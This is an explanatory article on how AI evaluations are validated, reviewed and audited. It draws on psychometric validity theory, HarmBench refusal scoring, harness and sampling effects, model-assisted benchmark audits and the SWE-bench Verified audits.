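# Validating and reviewing AI evaluations, and using unreviewed tests in release decisions

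## What does it mean to validate an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives a model tasks, scores its behaviour and supports a claim about the model. Developers of large language models run many evaluations before a release. Some are benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Others are evaluation categories, which are groups of test cases for one kind of behaviour or risk, such as self-harm or controlled substances, with one result for each group. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document published with the model. Several have also published a safety framework, a policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions.

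Validating an AI evaluation means gathering evidence that its scores support how people interpret and use them. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers have long had to explain how they know that a questionnaire measures anxiety, say, and not something else. AI researchers have adopted the vocabulary because they face much the same problem. They can't observe a model's "safety" directly, so they infer it from the model's answers to questions that somebody chose.

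### One test, from property to release

Suppose a developer writes 400 harmful requests, runs a model on them and counts 380 refusals, a score of 95 percent. The developer then reports that the model reliably declines harmful requests, and treats this as a reason to release it. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim can be false, and the error can enter at any step.

Validity problems can enter before anyone writes a prompt. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument used to measure it, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity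 problems as slippage between these levels. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, someone has to decide whether a warning followed by half an answer is a refusal, and whether a request for copyrighted text is harmful in the same sense as a request for a chemical weapon. If nobody decides, two readers can interpret the same score of 95 percent differently.

The choice of test cases matters just as much. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 items from HarmBench, a public benchmark of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Of these, 100 concern copyright, 67 cybercrime and 56 chemical or biological harm. A model that fails every copyright item and passes the rest would score 298 out of 398, or about 75 percent. A model that fails all 67 cybercrime items and 33 of those on chemical or biological harm, and passes the rest,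 would get the same score, though few people would call the two models equally safe.

Test material or answers can also leak into a model's training data, which is called contamination. A model trained on the 400 requests may have learned to refuse those requests and little else. The score may also depend on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings the developer uses to run the model. A model may behave differently under another system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's words), so a score from one harness may not carry over to the product customers get.

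Next, a grader has to decide whether each response passes. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. A common program searches for stock phrases of refusal:

refusal rate = responses that contain a refusal phrase ÷ requests in the test

*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) points out that the lists of phrases used to detect refusals differ from one work to another, so the same responses can produce different refusal rates. A response that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions could count as a refusal. Model graders can avoid this mistake, but they can disagree with each other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares two graders from different developers. Their results correlated at 0.990 on over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request, but at only 0.356 on harmful compliance. The disagreement was concentrated in responses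 with partial disclaimers or indirect help, which are the cases a safety test most needs to get right.

Even with sound grading, an average over 400 items supports a claim about "the tendency to refuse" only if there is one such tendency behind the items. Stewart and colleagues call this assumption the warrant: the item results are the data, the statement about the model is the claim, and the warrant connects them. They tested it on HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks. Their method, item response theory, estimates traits of the models and properties of the items together. The probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

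$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})\right)$$

where θ is the model's level on each of *d* hidden traits, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a single tendency drove the results, a version with one trait should predict withheld responses about as well as a version with several. It did worse. The simplest one-trait model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.470, and the best one-trait model 0.322. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and copyright reached 0.258. Stewart and colleagues limit the finding to this pool of models, which is small for the method and contains many relatives. Still, on this evidence a HarmBench average is a blend of several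 behaviours.

The last step is to check whether the claim supports the decision. Suppose the claim is true, and the model declines 95 percent of such requests. The developer may reasonably release the model if the 20 requests it answered concerned various minor matters, but the claim is a poor reason for release if they were all about biological weapons.

These errors can also compound. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) gives the example of an evaluation that loses 30 percent of its valid signal in the tasks, 20 percent in the simulated users and 25 percent in the grading. Multiplying what remains at each stage (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75) leaves at most 42 percent of the signal. Caban offers this calculation as a heuristic, and it assumes that the losses are independent.

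### Reliability and the kinds of validity evidence

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Developers commonly let language models sample their answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and help on the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats each of 100 harmful prompts as having its own probability of refusal, which a single run shows only in part. The precision of a score also depends on the number of prompts. If the 400 requests are a random sample of all the requests the developer has in mind, a score of 95 percent has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

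A reliable test can still be wrong. Graders may agree perfectly about responses to badly chosen tasks, which Caban calls "agreement on distortion". *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The developer can check reliability by running the 400 prompts twice, but has to measure refusal some other way to check validity.

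A committee of the American Psychological Association set out the main kinds of validity evidence in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained and extended its work. Content evidence shows that the test items fairly sample the range of behaviour being tested. For the refusal test, that means first defining the range of harmful requests and then sampling from it systematically, instead of collecting prompts that come easily to mind. Coverage can have large gaps. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant coverage, while evading human oversight and self-replication had none.

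Criterion evidence compares the score with an outcome that people care about for its own sake. The evidence is predictive if the outcome comes later, and concurrent if both are measured at about the same time. For example, an employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks wants to know whether the score predicts good work. For the refusal test, the outcome would be how often the released model actually helps people do harm. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that evaluators should think first about predictive validity, and also asks about external validity, which is whether a result from artificial laboratory conditions holds outside them. Criterion evidence is hard to get in practice because there is no record of public use before release, and the developer holds most of that record afterward.

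Convergent evidence shows that a test agrees with other measures of the same property, while discriminant evidence shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of different properties. A lack of discriminant evidence can be enough to invalidate a test. Campbell and Fiske cite the George Washington Social Intelligence Test as an example. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, but each correlated at between 0.31 and 0.48 with the mental-alertness subtest of the same format, so there was little sign that the test measured a separate social intelligence.

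Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks that share a concept often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test for social bias, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, although it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement has more than one possible cause. One of the tests may be invalid, or their makers may have meant different but defensible things by the same word. Few if any benchmarks have themselves been validated, so there is no trusted benchmark to compare a new one with.

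Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the term for properties, such as anxiety, that no single outcome or list of behaviours fully defines. Harmful refusal seems to be one of these. Validating a test of such a property is like testing a scientific theory. The researcher states what else should be true if the test measures the property, then checks whether it is. This can begin from a fallible standard. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and later came to trust the thermometer more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) provides a rubric for validation. Its criteria are a precise definition, a design that captures more than surface behaviour, convergence with related measures, separation from neighbouring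 properties, and tests of rival explanations such as memorisation.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treated the other kinds of evidence as part of construct validity and named two general threats to it. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the property it is meant to measure, or its scores may reflect something besides that property. In one example of the second threat, some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, so their scores are invalidly high. Contamination can raise a language model's scores in much the same way.

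### A claim and a use, not a test

Most validity theorists would apply the word "valid" to what people infer from a benchmark's scores, rather than to the benchmark itself. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," wrote Cronbach and Meehl. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people base on them, and in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) he called it a matter of degree that new findings can raise or lower. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) drew two consequences that bear directly on release decisions: more ambitious claims need more support, and validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it.

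Stewart and colleagues take a stricter view from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. On this view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This makes validity a property of the test itself. On either view, a developer who says that a model "refuses harmful requests" needs evidence for that statement, so the dispute matters less to developers than it might seem.

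Because validity depends on use, a test can be good enough for comparing two models but not for declaring either of them safe. Suppose the previous version of a model scored 90 percent on the 400 requests and the new version scores 95. The requests are milder than those a determined attacker would write, so both scores overstate how well the models would refuse real attacks. If both are inflated by about the same amount, the new version is still better at refusing. But the comparison doesn't show how far the 95 percent would fall against real attackers, whether the requests cover the harms that matter, or what failure rate is tolerable, and the developer would need to know all three to call the new version safe.

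*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to both models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If the grader counts every response with a disclaimer as a refusal, and the new version has only learned to add disclaimers, the five-point gain could be entirely stylistic. For the comparison to be valid, the grader's errors must affect both models equally. Even if a composite score ranks two models correctly overall, it cannot show that one is safer on a particular harm, as the HarmBench arithmetic above demonstrates.

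An evaluation can also have several uses. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a list of four: engineers look for faults during development, customers choose a model, operators and regulators judge whether a model is ready to deploy, and researchers study what models can do. Evidence that a refusal test helps engineers find faults does little to show whether a regulator should rely on it.

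### Validation, peer review, replication and audit

Validation produces evidence about what a score means. In peer review, qualified people who did not make the test judge its design and claims. In a replication, other people run the test again to see whether they get the same result. In an audit, people check the tasks, answers, scoring and results item by item, usually after publication. A test can have any of these without the others.

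A published benchmark may lack validation. In a survey of 445 benchmarks that Branford and Kraft summarise, a little under half reported none. If a second laboratory runs the 400 requests through the same harness and grader, it will probably get 95 percent again and reproduce every flaw in the prompts. Even if auditors confirm that each item is clear and each response is correctly graded, the test may leave out the harms that matter most. Conversely, if a developer compares its refusal scores with its own records of misuse and finds close agreement, it has validated the test, perhaps well, even without publication or peer review.

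Outsiders would have to take it on trust, though. Cronbach and Meehl held that a claim of validity is unsubstantiated unless the evidence is public, so that other scientists can criticise it and propose other interpretations. A system card only partly meets this standard. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), it may be authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but it is not independent evidence of comparative safety. How much outsiders can check depends largely on whether the developer releases results for individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that average scores hide most validity problems. The HarmBench analysis, which was possible because HELM Safety publishes a score for every model on every item, supports this.

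A provisional evaluation is a test that is used before its validation or review is complete. Cronbach and Meehl argued that an unpublished test should be used only for research until it has shown some validity, and that nobody is justified in basing a final decision on it until the evidence is in. At best, they thought, it can suggest something for other evidence to confirm. But they were writing about psychological tests of individual people, and a developer facing a new risk may have no better test.

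### The pace of testing

A test can lose its value while people wait for the evidence. It is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them. In practice, researchers look at how tightly the leading models' scores cluster, which can happen some way below a perfect score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses an index, exp(−R²), where R is the spread among the top models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that spread. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same index to the top five models and classes values of 0.9 and above as very high saturation. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had an index of 0.92, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had an index of 0.22.

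New benchmarks are "created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). A study that Ulurmak and Kurban report partly supports this. Of the 60 widely used benchmarks it covered, 29 showed high or very high saturation, as did 42.9 percent of those less than two years old. Some benchmarks stay in use after they saturate. RealToxicityPrompts, a test for toxic language, could no longer distinguish between versions of GPT by 2023, but it was still widely used after 2024.

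How long reviews take is harder to establish, but HELM Safety is one example. The suite dates from 2024, and Stewart and colleagues' audit of it appeared in October 2026. By then, models passed an average of 92 to 94 percent of the items in three of the four datasets that might measure harmful refusal. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 67 percent, still had results varied enough for an item-by-item analysis.

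## What does a review of a benchmark check?

A reviewer of a benchmark checks each step its makers took, from deciding what to measure to drawing claims from the scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this for 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, the survey that Branford and Kraft summarised. The survey found weaknesses in nearly all of the benchmarks, although each had passed peer review at a leading conference.

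Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those articles, kept the 445 that met the inclusion criteria, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. For most articles, only one expert answered the questions. When a second expert also answered them for a random sample of 46, the average agreement beyond chance was 0.524, where 1 would be perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the same answer about 76% of the time, so the survey's percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply.

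The survey led to eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. As a worked example, Bean and colleagues applied them to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | What the checklist asks for | Result for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | A precise definition, its scope and exclusions, and separate measurement of any parts | Clear definition, but the makers should assess reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately |
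| Measure only the phenomenon | Controls for unrelated skills, and checks on answer formats and automatic answer parsing | Arithmetic is a possible confounder; the makers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark itself should deal with this |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sampling that represents the whole range of tasks, quality checks, and items that test known model weaknesses | Varied starting prompts and human checks; reworded questions would help |
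| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The data's origin, strengths and weaknesses, the reasons for any changes, and scores on both versions | Not a problem, because the makers wrote new questions |
| Prepare for contamination | Tests for leaks, a held-out set of items, and a check on whether the source material is in common training data | Needs held-out items and a canary string (marker text that helps people detect copying) |
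| Use statistics to compare models | Sample size, uncertainty estimates, details of human raters, and metrics that allow for subjective labels | Large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Conduct an error analysis | Common failures, and whether they stem from something other than the property | None, though later researchers supplied one |
| Justify construct validity | Real-world relevance, reasons for the tasks and metrics, comparison with similar tests, and limitations | Good comparison with other mathematics sets, but little on how they relate to logical reasoning in general |

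Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They were less comfortable with its use as a test of logical reasoning.

### Definition, tasks and answers

A reviewer first needs to know what the benchmark is meant to measure. About 78 percent of the benchmarks in the survey came with a definition of the property being measured, but the experts classed 47.8 percent of those definitions as contested, because the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59 percent of the benchmarks therefore had either no definition or a contested one.

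A contested definition doesn't disqualify a test. People will keep disagreeing about "harmlessness", so a developer who waits for agreement will never test for it. The test's makers can instead choose one meaning and state what it excludes, and a reviewer can then check the items against that meaning. They should also say whether the property has parts, as it did in 61.2 percent of the benchmarks. Scoring those parts separately would make it easier to see the kind of mixture that Stewart and colleagues found in HarmBench.

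Subject experts can do some of this work before a benchmark is released. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) used outside reviewers with expertise in fields such as psychology, communication and human-AI interaction. For each metric, a reviewer judged whether it was relevant to the benchmark's goals, and then whether each of nine sample conversations tested it. The average relevance rating was 3.42 out of 4. Reviewers also marked each conversation pass or fail, and the model grader matched the majority human verdict in 83.3 percent of cases, though the paper does not treat that agreement as proof of validity.

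A reviewer next checks how the benchmark's makers chose its tasks. In the survey, 27.0 percent of benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, and another 12.3 percent relied on it entirely. Only 17.1 percent used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that people can work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger ones. Realism is another weak point, since fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

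The reviewer then has to check the answers. If 10 of 200 items have a wrong answer key, a perfect model scores 95 percent, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the key scores higher. Checking is harder when a task has several components. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. In one task, the instruction pointed to a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Either component could look fine to someone who read it alone. The benchmark's makers and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks in several rounds without noticing the error, which the makers later confirmed.

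### Scoring, human baselines and contamination

The most common scoring rule in the survey was exact matching, which 81.3 percent of benchmarks used for at least some of their items. It is consistent and easy to apply, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "1/2" in place of "0.5". Some benchmarks also require a structured format such as JSON, so a model can get the answer right and still fail on the formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

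A reviewer should also check that the scoring script matches the instructions. Another ScienceAgentBench task required the model to list drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, but the script checked for the drugs' names, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. If the grader is itself a model, it needs its own validation. Models graded at least some items in 17.1 percent of the surveyed benchmarks.

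About a third of the benchmarks (32.4 percent) compared models with people. Many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on such comparisons, and often mean only that a model beat the average human accuracy on a particular set of questions, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes. A reviewer would want to know who the people were, how many took part, and whether they had the same time and tools as the model. Beating untrained volunteers on medical questions is much less impressive than beating doctors. A human baseline can also expose faulty questions, because if qualified people keep getting a question "wrong", the answer key may be wrong.

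Contamination is difficult to rule out because developers rarely publish their training data in full. A reviewer can still check whether the items or their sources were already public, and whether the makers kept some items private. Another useful test is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Scores dropped significantly when researchers did this for GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues interpret as a likely sign of contamination. They also describe how developers fit their methods to a popular benchmark over the years, even without a leak, by keeping the techniques that raise its score.

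### The harness

Two laboratories can report scores on the same benchmark after running rather different tests. *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how this happens. It is a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, and gives its authors' own views. The main example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. Four public implementations word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures (how randomly a model picks its words) range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant on so few questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

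The effects are larger for agents, models that use tools over many steps. Their harness includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and passes its commands to a computer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer who tunes the scaffold to each model may get scores closer to what that model can do, but may also tune the scaffold to the benchmark.

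How an evaluator accesses the model also matters. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and a standard one. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned empty or truncated answers. One company applied the same level of reasoning whichever level Epoch AI requested. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on published scores, because Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do on its public results page.

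Memory limits can change a benchmark result. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. They explain that if the system enforces a memory limit with no headroom, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The run is then counted as the model's failure, even though the infrastructure caused it.

The evidence is more reassuring for simple question sets. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond independently and found no significant difference from developers' scores for any of the top models it tested. But the benchmark has only 198 questions, so this comparison could easily miss a gap of several points.

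A reviewer needs the prompt, sampling settings, scaffold, tools, host and resource limits, and the number of items that actually ran. OpenAI, for instance, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 334 of 477 problems would score 70 percent, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

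### Sampling error

Suppose a model passes 150 of 200 independent items, a score of 75 percent. With another 200 items from the same source it would probably score a little higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{200}}\approx 0.031$$

Here *p* is the share of items passed and *n* is the number of items. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 6 points, on either side, so it runs from 69 to 81 percent. GPQA-Diamond is almost the same size, so a spread from 74 to 80 percent between settings is weak evidence of a real difference. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

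Comparing two models takes more care. Suppose a second model scores 80 percent, a lead of 5 points. If each model had faced its own 200 items, the margin of error on the lead would be about 8 points. If both faced the same items, the calculation depends on where their results differ:

$$SE_{\text{difference}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where *b* is the number of items that only the second model passed and *c* the number that only the first passed. If *b* is 20 and *c* is 10, the margin is 5.3 points and the lead could be luck. If *b* is 11 and *c* is 1, the margin is 3.3 points and the lead is probably real. Someone who sees only the two averages can't tell these cases apart.

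The items may also not be independent. Test makers often write several variants of one scenario, and a model that fails one variant is more likely to fail the others. If the 200 items are 40 scenarios with five variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the score rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The margin of error on the score of 75 percent then grows from 6 points to about 9.

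Safety results are often near 100 percent, where the simple formula for standard error is unreliable. If a model passes all 200 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent would pass all 200 about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 15,000 times in a million similar requests.

In the survey, only 16.0 percent of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The calculations are simple, so this is probably the easiest weakness to fix. But these methods account only for chance variation and can't correct for badly chosen items.

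### The claims

Finally, a review checks what the makers say the scores mean. In the survey, 46.6 percent of the articles presented no evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. The other 53.4 percent did not have to meet a high standard, because the experts counted even a mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 percent of the articles compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar property, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting.

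According to *Quantifying construct validity*, AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. For example, they report a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. An error analysis is one way to test this stronger claim. The claim gains support if models fail the problems because they reason badly, but if they fail because they misread the question or format the answer wrongly, the benchmark is partly measuring something else.

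### What conference reviewers ask for and can check

Peer review at a conference covers only part of this. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for such work. NeurIPS (2026) renamed it from the Datasets & Benchmarks Track to the Evaluations & Datasets Track and said it would treat evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right. The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers requires authors to explain what claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. Validity theorists ask similar questions.

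The NeurIPS 2026 reviewing guidelines list four general criteria: quality, clarity, significance and originality. For a benchmark, reviewers must judge the rigour of the task design, the choice of items and the evaluation setup, and whether the authors deal adequately with saturation and overfitting. They also consider whether another team could re-run the benchmark from the paper. If the benchmark includes a new dataset, they check that they can access it and that its documentation covers biases, limitations and intended uses. An automated report helps with technical matters such as broken links.

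The benchmark criteria do not include a human baseline or an error rate for the answer key, so each reviewer decides whether to examine these. There is also no minimum number of items to check by hand. In 2026, reviewers had four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, and usually did the work alongside their ordinary jobs. Checking 1,000 items at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, where authors often put prompts and other details, and for datasets larger than 4 gigabytes the authors supply a small sample for inspection. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the design is sensible and whether the argument fits the results, but will probably read only a few of the items.

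The rules on code are a little inconsistent. The call for papers requires authors to release code when their main contribution is a reusable artefact such as a benchmark suite. Under the guidelines, however, code for a benchmark is "strongly encouraged", and reviewers should weigh the authors' explanation if the code is missing.

The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues surveyed date from 2024 or earlier, so they passed review under older rules. Reviewers may catch more weaknesses under the new rules. The survey shows that many weaknesses get through conference review, but because it had no comparison group of rejected papers, we can't tell from it how many the reviewers stopped.

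### What never reaches a reviewer

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out benchmarks that industry laboratories release without formal peer review. It also can't include tests that developers never publish. Outsiders can't tell whether these unpublished tests are better or worse than the 445 in the survey, because the evidence is private.

Some tests could hardly go through conference review. NeurIPS requires authors to make the data for accepted papers public, although it allows controlled access in rare cases where this is necessary for ethical reasons or in the public interest. A developer may want to keep safety prompts secret so that nobody trains a model on them, or because the prompts are dangerous. Conference review can also take too long. In 2026 authors had to submit full papers by 6 May and learned the decision on 24 September, 20 weeks later, so a developer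 who writes a new test in June for an August release can't wait for it.

Review for publication covers only one version of a benchmark. If a developer later drops some items, changes the grader or builds a new scaffold, they are using a variant the reviewers never saw.

### Models as reviewers

NeurIPS forbids reviewers in this track from using language models in their reviews. Elsewhere, researchers have begun using models to read benchmarks item by item, which people don't have time to do.

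Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, gives a model each task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and description of the computing environment. The model looks for contradictions between them and cites its evidence. The tool found the faults in ScienceAgentBench, where the makers confirmed 12 defects. Tu and colleagues then tried it on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, fixing 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13.

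Pooling the models also produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, which someone has to sort. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that did not match the experts' revisions. They classed 24 as strong possible inconsistencies and, after removing duplicates, were left with five distinct problems. The sorting took less than an hour and the audit cost less than $15, so the false alarms look tolerable. Some of the extra findings also pointed to problems the experts had missed. In one task, for example, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned, and all five models flagged it.

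Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a similar method on a much larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including some that developers report for their leading models and some that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The model flagged 25.7 percent of the tasks as having a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was highest for safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for mathematics. About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks were in the grading, which Wang and colleagues attribute to answers that need complicated rubrics or model graders.

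Some of the model's findings are wrong. When people reviewed 56 of the major ones, they judged 73 percent fully correct and 91 percent at least partly correct. If 73 percent of all the major findings were fully correct, roughly 19 percent of all tasks would have a major fault. This estimate is rough because people checked individual findings rather than tasks, and the sample came from 12 benchmarks. Their review doesn't establish that the figure for safety benchmarks is right. The audit's results also depend on what the model is given. Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on a smaller group of benchmarks, this time including records of agents attempting the tasks. On average, the original audit had flagged only 53 percent of the major problems found with those records.

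Another test compared the auditing model's findings with fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed without seeing those findings. The fixes covered 21 separate problems. The model found 14 of these exactly, or 17 counting partial matches, so it would have helped the maintainers but left some faulty tasks in place.

Checking for contradictions between files is the easier part of a review. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also asked a model to judge a benchmark's construct validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and to give an overall verdict. In their system, one model writes a benchmark, other models attempt it, and the benchmark goes back for revision if the judge objects. In one run without human guidance, the main solver got a perfect score on each of the first three versions, so the score alone could not distinguish between them. But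 the judge failed the first version on all five criteria and the third on only two.

The judge's comments were often specific. It found answers in files that the solver could read, and programming bugs so well known that models had probably memorised them. It also found that one benchmark cited a textbook chapter, but the saved file was the home page of a school of public health. These examples show that a model can notice such defects, but not how often it misses them. The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote, attempted and judged the benchmarks, so an error it cannot recognise could survive every stage. Detailed human direction still helped a great deal, and Li and colleagues say they do not yet know how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth measuring.

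## What do audits find in benchmarks already in use?

Auditors often find faulty tasks in benchmarks that developers already rely on, and in one case the maintainers corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems. By the time an audit appears, developers have usually published scores and drawn conclusions from them. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI helped build an improved version in 2024. In February 2026 it dropped that version and recommended a successor, and in July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation.

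### How OpenAI built and dropped SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes each task from a real issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the human fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

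The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is also valid. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug was that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a solution had to display a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a separate discussion, which the model never saw.

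OpenAI, which used the benchmark as one measure under its safety framework, worked with 93 Python developers to remove such tasks. The developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

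An early outside check was fairly reassuring. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of the whole benchmark was faulty. They judged the tasks strictly because they wanted an upper bound on the error rate.

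OpenAI reached a much harsher verdict eight months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. OpenAI found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

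The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a capable model kept failing them, and an unfair test is one possible reason for that. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full benchmark of 500. Unfair tests are probably much rarer among the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit, since o3 solved those consistently.

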